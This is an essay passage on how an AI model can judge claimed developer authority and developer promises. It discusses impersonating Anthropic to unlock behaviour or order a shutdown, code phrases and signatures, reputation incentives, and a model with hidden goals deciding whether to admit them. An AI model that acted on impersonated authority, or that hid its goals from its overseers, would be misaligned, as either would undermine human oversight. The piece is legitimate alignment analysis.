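Anthropic asks Claude to trust it more than the businesses and people who use Claude, which gives others a reason to impersonate it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It also asks Claude to examine requests to unlock behaviour it normally avoids more closely than requests to be more careful.

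The second rule makes sense because it considers how much harm a mistake could do. If a stranger posing as Anthropic asks Claude to leave out dangerous details, Claude does little harm by agreeing, whereas giving the stranger those details could do real harm. But an order that sounds cautious can be harmful too. The false Chris ordered a shutdown, and somebody who could stop a hospital's agents by asking them to be careful could hurt patients. An agent therefore needs some evidence before obeying an order to stop if other people depend on its work.

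Claude can also be suspicious of a claim without knowing what would count as verifying it. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists the handling of claimed authority as an open question. A model that rejected every message sent in its developer's name would be hard to fool this way, but it would also reject real messages from the developer.

### Can a developer make a believable promise to its own model?

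A developer may have good reasons to want its model to believe what it says, such as when it tells the model that an emergency is real and not a test, or promises to act on the model's objections if the model states them openly. Lukas Finnveden argued in *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that developers should commit to honesty towards AI systems, partly so that people and AIs with different goals could make deals. Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it hopes to find ways for Claude to trust Anthropic when it matters, but that it has to balance honesty towards Claude against the need to test Claude in artificial scenarios.

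The model must determine whether the message comes from the developer and whether it is true. A digital signature could help verify the message's source but not its truth, because a developer can also sign false statements. Wielenberg's believer has the same problem, since knowing that a statement is God's word does not establish that it is true.

The main objection is that a developer who can stage any message can also stage the credential that is supposed to prove it genuine. The developer trained the model to recognise the key, supplies the program that checks the signature, and writes the text that reports the result. A real promise and a realistic test of how the model reacts to promises could therefore look identical to the model. If they do, the credential is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), and sending more credentials through the same channel will not change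 that.

A developer could help its model recognize real promises by reserving a phrase for statements it guarantees to be true and never using that phrase in tests. Suppose the developer makes ten real promises and stages 990 false ones in tests, all in the same style. The model should think any one of them is 1% likely to be real. If the developer marks only the real promises with the phrase, and outsiders copy it in ten false promises of their own, a marked promise is 50% likely to be real. If outsiders can't copy the phrase and the developer keeps its word, every marked promise is real.

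The reserved phrase works much like a family code word. A digital signature would be harder for outsiders to copy, but both methods limit what the developer can test. To see in advance how its model will react to a promise marked with the phrase or signature, the developer would have to test it with fake ones. Even a few fakes would break the guarantee that every marked promise is real, and a model informed of this should trust the mark less.

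The other reply is reputation. A model can't see what its developer will do, but it may have read in its training data about what the developer did before. Employees, outside testers and journalists may expose a broken promise, and later models may then learn of it. The developer therefore has something to lose, and a lie pays only if:

gain from the lie > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a lie would gain a company $10 million, and exposure would cost it $100 million in lost trust. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected cost is $20 million and the lie loses money on average. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is only $5 million and the lie is profitable. Reputation therefore protects a model best when other people can see whether the developer has kept its promise. It gives little protection against a secret test, or against a lie worth more to the developer than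 all its future credibility.

The developer also chooses the training data, so it could remove reports of its broken promises or invent a record of kept ones. That would take more work than staging one conversation and would involve more people who might reveal it, but it is still possible, and the model has no independent copy of the public record to check against. Someone who stole the model's weights would pose a different danger, because they could exploit the model's trust in the developer without caring about the developer's reputation.

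A model can sometimes act sensibly without knowing whether it is being told the truth. According to Mowshowitz, under the current Model Spec a model "should treat the side effects of its actions as real", even when the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. Following this rule in a simulation may make a model needlessly cautious, but mistaking a real situation for a test could do lasting damage. The rule helps less when the right action depends on whether a promise is true. For example, if a model with hidden goals is promised that it won't be harmed if it admits them, it has to decide whether to believe the promise.
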